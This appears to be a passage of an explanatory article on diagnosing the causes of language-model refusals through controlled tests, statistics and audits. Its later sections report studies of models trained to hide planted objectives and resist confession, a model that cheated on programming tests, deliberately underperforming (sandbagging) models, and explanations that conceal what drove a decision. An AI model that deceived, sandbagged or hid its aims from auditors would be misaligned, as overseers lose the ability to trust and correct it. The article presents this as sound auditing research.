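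| GitHub Copilot | Outer filter comparing text | When the training data ended | None, only dates for related products | Whether the date belongs to the data or the filter's index |
| Claude Fable 5 | Classifiers around the model | How much of biology was off limits | Anthropic's later account | Whether some errors reflect associations inside Fable |
| Unfamiliar names | Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Whether the model recognises a name | Facts the model could complete, and songs newer than its data | Whether a fact is missing or the model failed to recall it |
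| Described users | GPT-3.5 | The politics it attributes to a user | Surveys of voters and football fans | Whether it inferred politics or reacted to other details |
| Forbidden topics | DeepSeek-R1-70B | The topics it refuses | Tulu 3's published safety data, which test the method only | Which refusals the developer intended |
| Word scores | Qwen3.5-4B and seven other models | How far each word pushes a model towards refusing | Refusals measured with new words and prompts | Whether the scores reflect danger, taboo or grammar |
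| Silenced biases | Ten open models | Preferences behind the refusals | None | Whether the alteration revealed preferences or created them |

Researchers ruled out an outer filter most convincingly by running the model without one. The studies of Gemma, DeepSeek-R1-70B, the word scores and the silenced biases all did this with downloaded weights, and Copilot users can switch its filter off. Ignorance is easy to rule out when a model gives the missing information under other conditions, as the DeepSeek model did about Tiananmen Square. Chance cannot explain GPT-3.5's gaps of about 30 points between declared liberals and conservatives, but it could easily explain the position of the single Vietnamese-American persona.

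Outsiders had the most trouble excluding a developer rule as the cause of a refusal, because companies rarely publish their rules. They could settle the question for Fable's biology filter only because Anthropic chose to describe it.

### Weighing three causes against each other

Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss a harmless subject, and an observer has already excluded ignorance, chance and judge error. The observer gives each of the other three causes a probability of one third and runs two tests. In the first, the chatbot still refuses when the observer paraphrases the suspicious word. In the second, the refusals extend to related concepts that no published policy names. The table gives invented probabilities of each result under each cause:

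| Cause | Still refuses a paraphrase | Extends to related concepts | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned association | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Keyword filter | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Developer rule | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

By Bayes' rule, each cause's new probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by the number in the last column. The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel:

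$$P(\text{association}\mid\text{both results})=\frac{0.56}{0.56+0.01+0.14}\approx 0.79$$

The probability of a keyword filter falls to 0.01 and that of a developer rule to 0.20. The paraphrase test alone would have given 0.50 for a learned association, 0.06 for a keyword filter and 0.44 for a developer rule, so it nearly eliminates the filter but hardly separates an association from a rule. Most of the evidence separating those two comes from the test with related concepts.

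Multiplying the two columns assumes that the tests are independent once the cause is fixed, which may not be true. For example, a filter with an unusually long list could contain both the paraphrases and the related concepts, so it would pass both tests for the same reason. In the extreme case, every refusal that extends to related concepts also survives a paraphrase. The probability of both results is then the probability of the second, which is 0.7, 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the cause. These add up to 1, so they are also the new probabilities of the causes. The association is still the most likely cause at 0.70, but the keyword filter is about seven times as likely as it was when we assumed independence.

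The starting probabilities matter too. For a question about Tiananmen Square, someone who knows the Chinese regulations might start with 0.8 for a developer rule and 0.1 for each of the other causes. If the same two results are treated as independent, the probability of a rule falls to 0.66 and that of an association rises to 0.33.

Omitting a possible cause can distort the observer's conclusion more than either problem. Stable Diffusion's filter compared embeddings instead of letters, and a filter of that kind would react to paraphrases and related concepts much as a model does. Suppose the observer adds it as a fourth cause, gives all four a starting probability of one quarter, and assigns it the same 0.8 and 0.7 as the association. The association and the embedding filter then each have a probability of 0.44. Further paraphrases cannot separate them, because both causes would produce the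 same results. The observer needs another kind of test, such as running the same weights without the filter.

### Changing one thing at a time

The basic control is a matched pair, two requests that differ in only one way. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used matched pairs to study decisions about job candidates, loans and university applications. A language model read 30 sample applications and suggested factors that might influence a decision, such as religion or fluency in Spanish. For each factor, the researchers created two versions of every application. They discarded factors whose versions differed in other ways, then gave the remaining pairs to the model under test.

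They drew their hypotheses from 30 applications and tested them on separate data, using between 766 and 2,500 applications. The swimsuit example and the Chargers result lacked this separation.

Arcuschin and colleagues analysed the pairs with McNemar's test, which ignores pairs with the same outcome and asks whether the others lean in one direction. Here is how it would work for refusals, with 200 matched pairs and invented numbers:

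| | Refuses version B | Answers version B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses version A | 80 | 30 |
| Answers version A | 12 | 78 |

The model refuses version A 55% of the time and version B 46% of the time. If these were two unrelated sets of 200 requests, the p-value would be about 0.07. The paired test uses only the 42 pairs with different outcomes, which split 30 to 12. If the change of wording made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 0.8% of the time. Pairing helps because some requests are much more likely than others to draw a refusal, and comparing two versions of the same request removes that variation.

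An observer who tries many words also needs stronger evidence for each. Arcuschin and colleagues divided the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of factors tested. With 50 words, the limit would be 0.001, and the 0.8% result would no longer count. Even with this correction, about a third of the biases they report have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the size and even the direction of those effects remain uncertain.

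One paraphrase is not enough, because wording affects refusals in ways unrelated to the concept under study. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found in their study of persona prompts on 16 open models that models tended to refuse more when the instructions did not insist on an answer. A less insistent paraphrase could therefore raise refusals even if it removes the word suspected of causing them. With five or ten paraphrases of each version, an observer can check whether the gap in refusal rates between versions is larger than the variation among paraphrases.

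Researchers should also report the exact model version, number format, settings and date for every test. Perplexity's retrained DeepSeek model refused sensitive topics in one number format but not in another. The style of refusals also changes over time. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4% or less. A program that finds refusals by searching for "I'm sorry" would wrongly show a sharp drop in refusals.

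The most informative control is to run the same weights without the filter, which Anthropic can do by comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5. Developers can similarly test the effect of a rule taught in training by training two models that differ only in their safety examples. Outsiders can rarely make either comparison with a commercial model.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose a model refuses one group of users 44% of the time and another 54% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the formula used earlier for Fable's hidden safeguard gives

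$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.44\times0.56+0.54\times0.46)}{(0.54-0.44)^2}\approx 390$$

trials in each group. These have to be independent, and repeated tries at one request are not. If a model refuses a request once, it will probably refuse it again.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, corrected for the same problem when they ran several audits of each model. With $n$ tries in total, $m$ tries at each request and a correlation $\rho$ between tries at the same request, the number of independent trials they are worth is

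$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If an observer tries each of 39 requests 10 times, and the results for the same request have a correlation of 0.5, the 390 tries provide only as much information as about 71 independent ones. To get the equivalent of 390 independent tries, the observer would need about 215 requests per group, with 10 tries each. Adding requests therefore helps much more than repeating the same ones, although matched pairs would reduce the number needed.

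Finding out how a model usually responds to a particular request still requires repeating it. Larsen compared the label of a single response from Llama 3.1 8B with the most common label over repeated tries. The two agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends one response at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. That many responses are enough to classify a request but far too few to measure its refusal rate precisely.

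Depending on the model, between 5% and 12% of prompts received more than one label over five runs, even at temperature 0. Larsen attributes this partly to small differences in how graphics cards do the arithmetic and partly to the judge.

### Errors in counting refusals

The 89% agreement between the two judge models in Larsen's study sounds high, but most responses were refusals, so two judges labelling at random in the same proportions would already have agreed on about 71%. A statistic called *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judges achieved:

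$$\kappa=\frac{0.89-0.71}{1-0.71}\approx 0.62$$

In the study of word scores, one of the judges Zhang and colleagues used matched the human label on 95.1% of 2,250 responses. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 97.9%. The judge correctly classified 95.9% of the refusals and 94.2% of the other responses.

Errors of this size matter most when refusals are rare. If the true refusal rate is 1%, this judge would report about 6.7%, because it would mislabel 5.8% of the answers as refusals. If its error rates are the same for two groups, it cannot create a gap between them, and a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 9. But it could create a gap if it mislabeled more of the answers to one group, perhaps because they contain more warnings. If it mislabeled 10% of the answers to that group, and both groups had a true refusal rate of 10%, it would report about 19% for that group and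 15% for the other.

Judges can also disagree without making any mistakes, because they use different definitions of refusal. For their main label, Zhang and colleagues count a response as a refusal only if it contains a sentence in which the assistant declines. Such a response counts even if the requested content follows, but a silent change of subject does not. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instead instructs human evaluators to count a response as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the core information. The same response could therefore receive opposite labels in the two studies.

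Whether partial refusals count as refusals can change a study's conclusion. Gondil asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then checked the predictions in a fresh conversation. When partial refusals counted, GPT-5.2 predicted more accurately than Llama 3.1 405B (88.9% against 80.0%). When only full refusals counted, Llama was more accurate (79.7% against 56.8%). Llama's accuracy barely changed because it seldom gives partial refusals.

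### Safe completions

OpenAI now deliberately trains its models to give partial answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that the company used to train ChatGPT models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. For GPT-5, it switched to a method based on the safety of the answer. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a *safe completion* that gives general guidance without operational details, and a refusal that suggests an alternative.

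During training, each response receives a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

$$r=h\times s$$

In an example with invented scores, a full answer to a borderline request might be perfectly helpful but unsafe, so multiplying helpfulness by safety gives a reward of 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a general overview 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Training with this reward would favour the overview.

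A model trained this way could have the same associations as its predecessor and a much lower refusal rate. Some of the information that an observer used to get from refusals is now in how detailed the model's answers are. One could measure this detail by listing ten basic facts that a complete answer should contain and counting how many the model gives. If it gives nine facts about one historical event and four about a similar one, the gap deserves the same scrutiny as a gap in refusal rates. The same competing explanations also apply, including that the model may know less about the second event.

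Yuan and colleagues also sent o3, a model trained to give the older, outright kind of refusal, two requests for exactly the same technical information. One read like an engineering question, and the other sounded slightly more like a plan to cause harm. The model answered the first in full and refused the second. The wording made the difference, so the refusal alone would not justify the common inference that o3 treated the information itself as forbidden. This is a single pair, chosen as an illustration, so it does not show how often wording changes the response.

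### The reasons that models give

The simplest way to find the cause of a refusal would be to read the model's explanation. Li and colleagues sorted the refusals from their 16 models into four groups by explanation. The explanation was harm, illegality or ethics in 70% of refusals, the model's own rules or policies in 6%, and inability to help in 1%. The other 23% had no explanation.

These shares reflect each developer's style more than the causes of the refusals. All the models received the same 200 prompts, but Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. If a model cites ethics equally often whatever the cause, then seeing it cite ethics doesn't change the probabilities in the Bayesian example.

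A refusal that gives no reason may still come from a rule. When o3 refused the second technical request, its reasoning included "Under policy we must refuse", but its reply to the user was a one-line apology. The reasoning is fairly good evidence of a developer rule here, because OpenAI trains such models to consult a written policy as they reason.

A claim of ignorance can also be false. In their guidelines for the judge, García-Ferrero and colleagues list "feigned ignorance" as a type of refusal, in which a model claims not to know well-established facts. A judge can recognise this for the theory of evolution, which any large model has learned, but it can't tell whether the same claim about an obscure person is true.

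Arcuschin and colleagues found many explanations that omitted a factor affecting the model's decision. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when an added sentence indicated that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. When adding that sentence changed the decision, only 12.4% of the model's responses cited religion. For one application, the model described the same level of debt as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other.

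Explanations are still far from useless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps others predict its next one. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then asked five other models to predict the answer to a slightly different question, with and without the explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

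$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some access to their own criteria.

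But about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

Gondil's study, unlike the previous two, is about refusals. The models predicted their own refusals with 80% to 96% accuracy overall, but they did worse near the refusal boundary, where a prediction would be most useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about 98.8% of the requests it almost never refused and 77.8% of those it refused 20% to 40% of the time. A model can also predict a refusal without being able to identify its cause.

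A model's stated reason for refusing is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test with a matched pair of requests. If the stated reason is that a request promotes violence, an observer can remove the violent element and leave the rest unchanged. If the model refuses the edited request just as often, the stated reason was probably wrong or incomplete.

### What access to the weights would add

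Many of these difficulties come from working with inputs and outputs alone. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that outside auditors need more, and recommend white-box access as well as "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Several of the paper's arguments apply directly to refusals. Black-box access does not let an auditor study an input or output filter separately from the model. The auditor's choice of questions shapes the result, and nobody can try every possible input. Language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they made them. Above all, a black-box test can show that a problem exists by finding an example, but it can't rule problems out.

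In one of their examples, which is close to the experiment with described users, an auditor wants to know whether a model treats liberals and conservatives differently. With black-box access, the auditor can only look for differences in the model's answers. White-box access also lets the auditor train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model won't treat the two groups differently. But a classifier that succeeds doesn't show that the model does treat them differently, because a model may represent a user's politics without using it to decide whether to refuse.

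Other researchers put more weight on the strengths of black-box tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls black-box access the necessary minimum. Black-box tests show how the system behaves in practice, whatever is going on inside it. This is an advantage for studying refusals, because users encounter the complete system, including its filters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also treats black-box access as the minimum and recommends deeper access when an audit must provide more assurance. Both positions are compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say. They disagree mainly about how much a minimal audit is worth.

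Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested the question by varying access, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own model. The answer depended on the task:

- To estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, more queries and computation helped more than deeper access.
- To detect whether a developer had substituted a false response for the model's real one, access was decisive.
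- To detect lies by four large language models, access to one hidden layer was crucial, and further layers added little.

Measuring a gap in refusal rates resembles the first task, so someone who can only query the model may, with enough queries, do nearly as well as someone who has the weights. Finding the component that caused the gap is more like the other two tasks. The comparison is loose because the first two experiments used small classifiers and none of the three involved refusals.

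### Audits in which the truth was known

Researchers can measure how well auditing works by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran such an audit on a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to ordinary queries did not. This is weak support for the argument for deeper access, because if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access.

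Sheshadri and colleagues made the test repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to admit to them. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to the weights. None of the white-box tools did as well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four points on those with the more effective training against confession. The average success rate over all the tools was 22.2% on the hardest group of models.

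These results suggest that more access does not always produce a better audit. The weights may still contain useful information, because the agent often failed to use the evidence its tools gave it. For example, one tool found features for programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent still missed the cheating.

The planted behaviour closest to a refusal was withholding information from users who might harm animals, which occurred in models with a strong concern for animal welfare. Through ordinary conversation, the agent identified this behaviour in 60 of 64 runs. On one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16. Withheld information may be easier to notice than a slight slant in an answer, although the two behaviours also differ in how often they appear.

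Success rates alone make auditing look better than it is, because they ignore false alarms. Even a successful run in AuditBench could include nine wrong guesses. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read 50 answers from an ordinary Llama model with no planted behaviour. When the answers were to direct questions about hidden behaviour, the auditor correctly concluded in only 8% of trials that there was none. It usually invented a vague goal, such as keeping users engaged. With two other ways of asking, it was right about half the time.

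In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a team look for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The team at first flagged all three harmless models. It classified one of the five models correctly, or two once it could train them.

Liu and Yang found the same combination of hits and false alarms in a simpler setting. They planted one flaw in each of 24 small models that predict outcomes for stroke patients, and had GPT-6 Astra examine them using only queries. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that a program could check failed the test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real features that were too small to count, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A language model's list of the topics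 it refuses could contain a similar mixture.

None of these audits required auditors to identify the cause of a refusal. Researchers could set up such a test by making several copies of an open model that all refuse the same harmless subject. One copy would have a keyword filter, another would be trained on refusals about that subject, and a third would be trained only on refusals about related subjects. Auditors who didn't know which copy was which would then try to identify the cause of each copy's refusals. Their results would replace the invented probabilities in the Bayesian example with measured ones.
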